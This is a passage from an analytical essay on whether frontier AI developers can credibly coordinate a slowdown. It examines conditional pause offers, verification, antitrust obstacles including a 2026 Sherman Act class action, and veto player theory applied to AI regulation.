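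In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* extended the same reasoning from safeguards to the pace of development. Favaro and Clark wrote that, given reliable verification, Anthropic would expect to slow its work or stop for a time, as long as the other leading developers demonstrably did so too. This wording leaves Anthropic some room to refuse. The condition also gives every developer near the frontier a veto over the promised pause, although Anthropic could still pause without them. That week, OpenAI took the different position that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

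The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacked the tools to pace the whole frontier. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, Nolan reports. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the full text and endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The letter is some evidence about the payoffs, since it shows that senior people at several rival companies want a joint slowdown to be possible. It is weaker evidence about what the companies would do. An early count found that about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, half of them at Anthropic. Support from SpaceX, which owns xAI, was missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favours much stronger measures, complained that the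 letter played down the danger of extinction.

State legislators then asked the companies to move from offers to negotiations. On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on all frontier laboratories to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The laboratories would negotiate it jointly, and independent third parties could verify it. The legislators didn't propose a speed, a trigger or a penalty, and they said the framework shouldn't replace government action, which they expected to be too slow. Antitrust law determines whether competitors may make such an agreement.

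Later that month, Amodei set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to one of them on its own, promising outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access like that of employees. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Anthropic cannot take the other two steps alone. In one, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would prevent such an agreement. In the other, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

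By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had added its 14-day waiting period, which Amodei called an experiment in a passage Häggström quotes. It had also put off training its next model until January. The Straits Times reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then, and that it used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

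In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asks much more of others than Anthropic accepts alone. The proposed legislation would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of frontier development. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The waiting periods are a rough measure of how much of Anthropic's restraint is conditional. Anthropic accepts 14 days alone, about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei would accept if the law bound everybody.

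Amodei believes that unilateral steps can also spread without an agreement, which he calls a race to the top. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. There is some evidence that practices spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of the first one, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have done so. However, companies give up far less by publishing a framework than by delaying a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to stay in front. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

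### What verification has to show

Anthropic needs evidence about the quality of competitors' safeguards before it has to keep the promise in its appendix to match careful competitors. Its June offer depends instead on evidence that others have stopped or slowed, and that nobody can use the slowdown to jump ahead in secret.

Favaro and Clark think that even detecting a violation, which is a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and the equipment it uses has many ordinary uses. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that verification regimes are possible, but such regimes took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark don't think AI developers have that long.

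Inspectors would have to know what a developer's chips are doing, not just what it releases, because it can stop releasing models and keep improving them internally. Even that may not be enough, since *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a rival could present forbidden work as safety research. Evaluators who can see the training process have a better chance of telling the two apart. A commenter on the essay suggested a cruder check that would be painful but easy to observe, which is to build no very advanced chip factories or giant data centres.

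A developer also needs good evidence about every relevant rival at once. In the assurance game where A must be more than 80 percent sure that its rivals will slow down before it does, suppose A has four rivals, any one of which could leave it behind. If A is 95 percent sure that each will slow down, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be about 81 percent sure that all four will, which is just enough. If it is only 90 percent sure of each, this falls to about 66 percent, and A keeps racing.

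Rivals also have to trust whoever does the checking. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff, do similar work and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. This is a good argument for giving evaluators legal backing, though even voluntary access gives rivals more information than they had before.

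### Whether a conditional offer costs anything

A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does may never have to keep its word. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June appeal was a genuine call to slow down and that he believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but says all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they get in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market listing.

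Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it is unenforceable and sending it does not itself change anyone's payoffs. In the assurance game, such a message may fail to persuade. A laboratory that intends to race gets 3 if its rival slows down and 2 if its rival races, so it has good reason to encourage its rival to slow down by promising to do the same. If sincere and insincere developers would make the same offer, the rival learns little from it about whether the developer is sincere.

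Karnofsky grants that the appendix, as written, has little upside or downside, but argues that it isn't worthless. If Anthropic found a way to rule out catastrophe from misaligned AI, he expects it would publish the evidence or offer to share it privately. If all the relevant companies did the same, their commitments would put real pressure on each to keep up.

Anthropic has also made some sacrifices in advance. A company that cared only about winning would be reluctant to delay training by six weeks when its rivals are a few months behind, or to let outsiders watch its work. These sacrifices make Anthropic's offer more believable than a promise alone, but they are still small, and even a company intent on winning might accept them to protect its reputation.

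Work on verification would be stronger evidence of a developer's sincerity, because a developer that merely wanted an excuse to continue would have little reason to build tools that would remove that excuse. In June, Anthropic promised to help build them, though The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the company didn't say specifically what it would do.

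## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

In September 2026, state legislators asked the frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework, which would require competitors to agree on how quickly to improve their products. American law usually forbids such agreements. Each company may speed up or slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it put off training its next model, but it takes on legal risk if it agrees on the pace with even one competitor.

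### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw many ordinary business contracts, so courts apply one of two tests. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds of agreement, most famously price fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification.

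Another per se violation is the output restriction, in which competitors agree to limit the production, development or availability of what they sell. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, its price will rise much as if they had fixed it. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a coordinated AI pause has the same form, because rival developers would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If a court treated a pause as a per se violation, the developers couldn't defend it by arguing that it prevented a catastrophe.

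A court might judge an agreement to slow down AI development under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. The Supreme Court took that approach in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), though it still found the limits on televised college football unlawful. It said that it ordinarily condemns output limits per se, but it made an exception because a sports league can't exist unless the competing teams agree on some things. AI developers would struggle to use this argument, since they already sell models without any such agreement.

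Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing that competition was bad for their industry.

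The precedent is awkward for AI developers because their main reason for wanting a joint pause is that competition makes them all move faster than is safe. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a safety test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never dealt with the developers. The difference is real but may be one of degree, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

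### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe in some detail how a coordinated pause could work. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes after somebody has investigated the danger and brought it within defined safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes the developers stop.

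In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and the only pressure to pause comes from the public. This carries little legal risk because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. But the developers must actually decide separately, because a court can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even if they never signed anything.

In the second version, the developers sign an agreement with one another to pause. This version carries the most antitrust risk of the four, because the developers would be promising each other to limit supply. A court could well find it illegal per se.

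In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with a mutual auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend because the rivals have no contract with each other, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Plaintiffs would probably call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the antitrust term for rivals coordinating through a shared partner.

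In the last version, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities. This largely removes the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors.

Of the three versions that don't rely on legislation, the one with the least legal risk is also the least dependable as a pause. Felstead explains that a pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, verification, and consequences for anyone who breaks it, and that each of these also helps to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A signed promise and inspection reports would give a laboratory the trust in its rivals that the assurance game requires, but a plaintiff's lawyer would also request them first as evidence of the agreement.

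OpenAI's charter contains a small example of the problem. It promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist another developer without that developer's consent. Carrying out the promise might therefore create an unlawful agreement, although its conditions are so vague that OpenAI may never carry it out.

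Some joint pauses might survive in court, but a company's lawyers also have to consider the cost of litigating and possibly losing. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe treble damages, or three times the harm they caused. Customers can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. Antitrust law therefore lets many people obstruct a joint slowdown, but none of them can use it against a developer that continues alone.

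It is hard to say how much this fear already deters cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 but used only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have been worried about regulators, but they may equally have wanted to keep their unreleased models secret. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over exemptions implies, because several existing routes offer some protection. The argument is most plausible for work such as sharing test methods and incident reports, which, unlike a pause, doesn't limit what anyone sells.

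### The class action of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic*.

The plaintiffs allege that the companies made their agreement largely in public, according to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The alleged harm is that subscriptions will be worth less if AI improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

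They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They also acknowledge the danger. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two of the statements in the complaint are about antitrust law itself. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI need not wait for one. The plaintiffs can argue that the companies therefore knew about the legal problem and went ahead anyway. However, Altman was talking about beginning work to provide confidence in AI safety, which could mean many things short of a joint slowdown.

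Proving an agreement looks like the hardest part of the plaintiffs' case. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need more than parallel behaviour to suggest a conspiracy. Executives who endorse an essay on the same day haven't obviously promised each other anything, and the statements reported in the press include no speed, date or penalty. But a public offer followed by public acceptance can form an agreement. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the services they pay for are worse than they would otherwise have been.

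No rulings in the case appear to have been reported by early December, so these remain allegations. But the plaintiffs sued only six days after the essay appeared, and a company considering a conditional offer now has to expect that someone will treat its rivals' replies as a conspiracy.

### The request for an exemption

In the September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them. To enable them, officials would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but wouldn't have to take part.

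The Trump administration first reacted publicly three days later. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors and protect the leading companies. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

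Congress had been less hostile earlier in 2026, when senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

AI companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In October the administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is an advantage that protects an established company from competitors. Some critics outside the administration agreed. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

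If all AI companies had to slow down equally, the leaders would stay in front, and costly safety rules might also keep newcomers out. Leaders that stopped alone would soon lose the advantage they are supposedly protecting. Ferguson's suspicion that a slowdown would shield the leading companies from competition is therefore more reasonable for an industry-wide slowdown, which is also the kind that could delay the frontier for longest.

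Not all antitrust enforcers have ruled out safety agreements. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

### Guidance, safe harbours and a duty to pause

The Justice Department and the FTC could help without new legislation by publishing guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, over the dissent of Ferguson, who was not yet FTC chair. In 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into the subject, and by July they were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. Felstead would like new guidelines to set out when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of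 reason. A group of developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter giving its view of a specific plan.

The antitrust experts consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, favoured guidance over other remedies. Most opposed an exemption, and several thought courts could already handle legitimate cooperation under the rule of reason. One disagreed, because agencies and courts would then have to weigh safety against lost competition. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids this, and it might lead them to accept many other social goals as excuses.

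Federal agencies can issue guidance on how they intend to enforce antitrust law, but it doesn't bind judges, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The subscribers in *Buist* could have sued even if the FTC had approved of everything Amodei wrote.

Protection against private suits would generally have to come from Congress. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already provides some protection for qualifying joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason and limiting damages to the actual harm, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to cover restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk. The process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review, and only specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, could trigger a restriction.

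Another precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI would let a developer warn its rivals that a model had failed a test, but Congress would have to write it more broadly to let them all agree to stop.

The main objection to any safe harbour is that it could shelter collusion. One Chamber expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Companies that meet to decide when to resume training will learn a lot about each other's products and release dates, which would also help them avoid competing on price. Felstead, who wants a safe harbour, agrees that AI companies should have no general exemption and that even a narrow one needs conditions to prevent abuse. Another expert warned that Congress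 might write rules that the technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily.

A legal duty to pause would address the fear of collusion better than an exemption, because public officials would set the thresholds and the companies would have nothing to negotiate among themselves. It would also bind developers that would never have signed an agreement. Companies could still lobby for thresholds that suited them. Felstead calls such legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term, since a federal duty would have to pass Congress. A state could impose its own duty, because antitrust law generally leaves room for restraints that states impose, but that duty would reach only developers under the state's jurisdiction, and Congress could override it.

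## Veto players and resistance to change

A legal duty to pause would solve the antitrust problem, but several bodies would have to agree before it became law. Premise 4 is that each additional consent required makes a change to the status quo less likely. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory around this idea in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare how easily different political systems can change policy.

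Tsebelis distinguishes institutional from partisan veto players. Institutional veto players get their power from a constitution, as the US House, Senate and president do. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition, each of which can stop a bill by withholding its votes even though no constitution mentions it. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) groups Italy with the United States because both have several veto players, although Italy has a parliamentary system and the United States has a presidential one. Greece and the United Kingdom, with their single-party governments, each have one veto player.

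*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) gives a procedure for counting veto players. The analyst first lists the institutions whose agreement the constitution requires. If a stable coalition controls one of these institutions, the analyst replaces it with the parties in that coalition. The analyst then removes every player whose veto makes no difference, given what the players want.

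### Which changes can pass

Suppose AI rules are placed on a scale of strictness from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a ban). Three veto players have their favourite policies at 3, 5 and 8, and each prefers policies closer to its own favourite. The winset of the status quo is the set of policies that all three prefer to the status quo.

| Status quo | Player at 3 accepts | Player at 5 accepts | Player at 8 accepts | Winset |
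|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 10 | nothing |
| 7 | 0 to 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 to 9 | nothing |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |

If the current rule is at 1, the player at 3 will accept any stricter rule below 5, because 5 is as far from its preferred point as 1 is. The other two would accept even stricter rules, so any point between 1 and 5 can pass. If the rule is at 4, no change can pass, because the player at 3 wants to relax it while the other two want to tighten it. No change can pass from 7 either, because the player at 8 refuses to relax the rule and the other two refuse to tighten it.

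The core is the set of policies that the veto players cannot unanimously agree to replace. Here it runs from 3 to 8 and depends only on the two outermost players. Adding a fourth player at 4 would not change the core, but adding one at 1 instead would extend it to run from 1 to 8, because that player would already have exactly what it wants at 1 and would block any move away from it.

Tsebelis says the others "absorb" a player such as the one at 4. The rule also holds when policy has several dimensions. If all the existing players prefer a proposal to the status quo, they are all on the proposal's side of the boundary halfway between the two. Anyone whose position lies among theirs is on that side too, and so also prefers the proposal.

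In France in the 1980s, for example, President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, refused to sign ordinances, a kind of government decree, from a right-wing majority. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which the president couldn't veto. When the president and the majority are from the same camp, the need for the president's signature is no real obstacle.

Premise 4 is therefore slightly too strong, because requiring another player's consent may not make a proposal harder to pass. Ten players spread between 3 and 8 on a policy scale block no more changes than two players at 3 and 8 do, while two players at 1 and 9 block more. If the current rule is weaker than any of the players would like, the most permissive player alone determines how far they can tighten it. An AI agreement could add many governments that favour strict limits without becoming harder to reach, but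 adding one that is happy with the present rules could stop it.

Policy stability also depends on a collective veto player's cohesion, meaning how similar its members are. If a chamber decides by simple majority and several issues are at stake, its members can form different majorities, and one of these may accept a small change that a single person at the chamber's centre would refuse. Fewer such changes can pass in a more cohesive chamber, so policy is more stable.

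Under a supermajority rule, cohesion has the opposite effect. If a chamber has five members at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and four must agree, it needs the member at 4 to tighten a weak rule and the member at 6 to relax a strict one. It therefore behaves like two veto players at 4 and 6. With members at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, it would behave like veto players at 3 and 7 and be harder to move. Political scientists have applied similar reasoning to the US Congress.

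Within the winset, the outcome depends on who makes the proposal. Suppose the current rule is at 1 and one of the three original players can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The player at 8 would propose a rule just short of 5, the strictest that the player at 3 would accept. The player at 3 would propose 3, and the others would agree because they prefer it to 1. The proposer's advantage is smaller when the winset is smaller. If the current rule is at 2, the player at 8 would propose just under 4 and the player at 3 would still propose 3. If it is at 4, it doesn't matter who proposes.

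### Why vetoes also protect strict rules

This theory does not favour weak rules over strict ones. If the rule in the example were at 7, the three players would keep it there, even though two of them would like it weaker. If it were at 10, they could relax it, but no further than 6. Tsebelis writes that veto players "per se do not produce any particular political results". They affect how stable policy is, so whether someone should want more of them depends on whether they like the current policy.

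Public finance offers a test of veto player theory because economists had a rival collective-action theory, which predicted that governments with many veto players would run larger deficits. They argued that each party in a coalition demands spending for its own supporters. Tsebelis expected instead that countries with many veto players would keep whatever deficits they already had.

Robert Franzese's study of budget deficits in advanced industrial countries supports Tsebelis. Countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing deficits, high in Italy and low in Switzerland, while single-party governments could change course. Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern for inflation in 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Federal systems, which have more veto players, tended to have persistently low inflation in rich countries and persistently high inflation in developing ones.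 These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparisons can't prove that the vetoes were responsible, but they do count against the idea that dispersed authority always makes policy laxer.

Stable legislation can also give courts and agencies more freedom. Suppose an agency reinterprets the rule at 4 so that it works like a rule at 7. The player at 3 would like to reverse this, but the player at 8 will not agree, so the new interpretation stands. The agency could equally have moved the rule from 7 to 4. Tsebelis attributes the US Supreme Court's large role in school desegregation and abortion rights to this freedom, since Congress and the president could seldom agree to overrule it by statute. Even if legislators were deadlocked over AI, courts and agencies could therefore still change how the rules worked in practice.

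Having few veto players allows change but does not cause it. A government with a single veto player will keep a policy if that player likes it. In *Constitutional rigidity matters*, Tsebelis similarly concludes that easy amendment rules are necessary but not sufficient for significant constitutional amendments.

### Tests on legislation

The best-known test is *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1999). It covers laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991, drawn from an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law. Governments produced fewer significant measures when their most extreme veto players were further apart ideologically, even after allowing for how long each government lasted and how much it differed from its predecessor.

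The effect was small and rested on only 75 significant laws, an average of five per country over the decade. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, calculates from the results that the most diverse coalition passed about one law fewer than a single-party government. The relationship is no longer statistically significant when four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, are excluded. Three of them had been in office for a very long time, which gave them longer to pass laws.

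Counting laws can also mislead. Bauer, Häge and Schneider (2004) point out in *Political and Societal Veto Players in Regulatory Reform* that a country which transforms an industry with one sweeping law will look more stable than one that passes five modest laws. They instead measured how far 21 rich democracies had reformed their telephone industries between 1980 and 2000, scoring each on whether it had turned the state operator into a company, sold it, and opened the domestic and international markets to competition. The simple veto player model did not explain the differences between countries, but a version that separated veto players who share responsibility from those who compete with each other did much better.

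Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They used more than 1,000 Economist Intelligence Unit country reports, checked against OECD surveys, to record about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over 20 years. Across all governments, the ideological distance between governing parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms.

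The distance between governing parties did affect reform in minimal winning cabinets, the coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. As that distance rose from its lowest to its highest value, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 to 14 a year. This makes sense because every party in such a cabinet has a veto, whereas a larger coalition can outvote a surplus member and a minority government needs opposition votes. The result supports the theory's basic logic but casts doubt on Tsebelis's practice of treating every governing party, and no opposition party, as a veto player.

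How much governments wanted change mattered about as much as the obstacles. Angelova and colleagues predict about 18 reforms a year when a government's position matches that of its recent predecessors, and about 25 when the distance between them is the largest in the data. Governments also introduced about a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank.

Other tests have produced conflicting results. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (2009) finds that veto players limited what ministers could do to unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 countries between 1973 and 2000. Angelova and colleagues also describe a study of Ireland that found only a marginal effect, and one by Bernhard Boockmann that found no effect on whether 17 democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions. Boockmann's study is the closest of these to the case of an AI treaty, which national veto players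 would also have to ratify, although a labour convention is a much smaller commitment for a country than halting a profitable technology.

Overall, the evidence for premise 4 is decent where each actor can in fact block a change alone, but weak where analysts have only assumed so. Most of it concerns parties within one government, who bargain every week and share an interest in staying in office. Rival states have neither advantage, so their disagreements could well be harder to settle, but these studies can't show how much harder.

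### Who has a veto, and what they want

Steffen Ganghof argues that it is hard to establish who has a veto and what they want without working backwards from the outcome. He does not dispute that actors with a veto use it to protect their interests, which is close to common sense.

Courts show why identifying veto players is hard. Tsebelis expects the political parties to absorb most constitutional judges, since the parties appoint judges whose views they know. But Ganghof found that this did not hold for German tax policy. Judges and politicians agreed in principle that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But the politicians also had to consider budgets and elections, and they nearly always settled on unequal rates, while the judges needed a legally defensible position. The court therefore became an important veto player.

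Tsebelis has reasons for the disputed rules about parties. Ignoring a surplus coalition partner can cause a government crisis, and a minority government usually sits near the political centre, where it can seek votes on either side. These expectations are reasonable on average, but the results of Angelova and colleagues suggest they fail too often to serve as a general rule. *Legislative Political Environments and Policy Outcomes* (2026) goes further and argues that the positions of all parties in parliament, including the opposition, define which policies are feasible.

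Measuring what veto players want is harder still. Tsebelis's 1999 study relied mainly on where experts placed parties on a general left-right scale, and Ganghof doubts that this captures their views on particular laws. If the prediction had failed, Tsebelis could have blamed the measurements, so its success is only weak support for the theory. This problem would be severe for AI, because a party's left-right position is a poor guide to its views on limiting training runs.

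Preferences can also change. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, and Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that those with more veto players cut theirs less. Yet left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts they would not normally have favoured. Ganghof argues that finance ministers had come to believe high rates no longer worked, and that this belief spread to the other veto players, who then had little reason to object. The Australian government passed its cuts even though it needed the Senate's agreement. Premise 4 assumes that opinions stay fixed, so it is of little use for explaining moments when everybody changes their mind together.

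The biggest risk in using veto player theory is explaining outcomes after the fact. Giuliano Bonoli, who studied pension reform in Europe, found that a British government with a secure majority had made significant concessions, which is unexpected in a country with one veto player. He then made the case fit the theory by treating parts of the British executive as separate players. Ganghof objects that the government may have realised that its plan would be too expensive or lose too many votes. An analyst who can choose the players and their wishes after seeing the result can explain any result. Anyone who blames the failure of an AI bill on "too many veto players" should therefore be able to name them and say what each wanted, using evidence other than the failure itself.

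Tsebelis's best defence is that a few principles seem to explain a wide range of things, including budgets, the survival of governments and the independence of courts. Researchers can also reduce the circularity by deciding in advance who the players are and what positions they hold. Angelova and colleagues did this by taking party positions from election manifestos, though manifestos are an imperfect guide to what a party will accept. Ganghof concludes that the theory has improved the study of institutions but works better as a framework than as a set of testable predictions.

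### Trades, electoral motives and better proposals

The worked example also leaves out bargaining over other issues. Suppose the players measure gains and losses in points on the scale and can compensate one another in other ways. Moving the rule from 4 to 5 leaves the player at 3 one point worse off and each of the others one point better off. The others can offer that player something worth more than its loss, perhaps money or support for another bill, and still gain overall. The move then passes, although 4 is in the core. A similar trade would bring a rule at 7 down to 5, so package deals make both weak and strict rules easier to change.

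Such deals are common in politics. Tsebelis accepts that trades across issues happen but leaves them out of his theory, because including them would make almost any outcome possible and "make any systematic analysis impossible". Ganghof agrees that little of general interest would remain without the assumption that such trades don't happen. This is a good reason to simplify a theory, but it isn't evidence that governments negotiating over AI would refuse to trade. They would still need a deal that each side has reason to keep without outside enforcement.

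Electoral motives can make agreement harder. An opposition party may reject a bill that it prefers to the current law because the government would get the credit. Ganghof expresses this as a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance a party will accept between a new policy and its favourite, divided by the distance between the status quo and its favourite. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is 1. If the player at 3 had a ratio of one half and the current rule were at 1, it would accept only policies between 2 and 4, and the winset would shrink to that range. A small coalition party that badly wants to stay in office might have a ratio above 1 and accept a slightly worse policy to keep the government going. Two actors with the same formal veto can therefore use it at very different rates.

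The players can also improve a proposal until the others accept it. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2025) models two rival groups that spend effort drafting policies. Each policy has a position, which people disagree about, and a quality that everyone values, such as low cost or competent administration. A player's satisfaction is the policy's quality minus the squared distance from the player's favourite position. On the scale above, moving from 4 to 5 raises the squared distance for the player at 3 from 1 to 4, so that player will agree if the new policy's quality is more than 3 units higher.

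In this model, a veto player with somewhat extreme views can be useful. The group that dislikes the status quo has to draft a more moderate and better policy to win that player over, and people in the centre may end up happier than if nobody had a veto. The group that likes the status quo has less reason to draft anything. Once the veto players are extreme enough, winning them over takes more effort than the change is worth, and both groups stop drafting. An AI developer with a veto over safety rules might likewise force regulators to write cheaper and more workable ones, if there were some rule it would accept.

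## What counts as the status quo in AI policy

Vetoes protect the status quo, so whom they help depends on premise 5, which says that the status quo is continued development. "Status quo" can mean the law in force, the outcome if nobody makes a decision, or the present state of the technology. These are much the same for a speed limit on a quiet road, but they differ for frontier AI. American federal law lets a company train a more capable model without a licence, and if Congress leaves that law alone for two years, the models it permits will be very different from today's. A legislator who votes down an AI bill therefore keeps the law as it is while the technology continues to change.

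The reversion point is the outcome if nobody makes a decision. *Adventures in consensus* (Bruenig, 2013) gives an example from an Occupy protest camp that made decisions by unanimous consent. Somebody proposed a smoking ban and others blocked it, but a proposal to allow smoking would have failed too. Whether people could smoke therefore depended on a prior rule about what they may do when the camp has decided nothing.

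Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, describe two common reversion rules for talks between countries. If talks fail, either an existing joint arrangement continues or each country goes back to deciding for itself. The least enthusiastic country has the advantage when countries decide for themselves, since the others need its consent to get anything new, but once an arrangement exists, the advantage moves to the country that likes it most. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in force, any permanent member could veto lifting them. The treaty on trade in endangered species requires a two-thirds majority to ban trade in a species and the same majority to end the ban, so just over a third of the votes can keep a ban in place.

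No treaty limits frontier AI, so if negotiations over a pause fail, each government decides for itself. Most then leave the decision to developers. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models but doesn't require permission to train one. China comes closer to an approval system. Companies there must register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, but the rule doesn't cover models they develop and keep to themselves. Premise 5 is therefore right about the reversion point for development, though less so for release.

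### Policy drift

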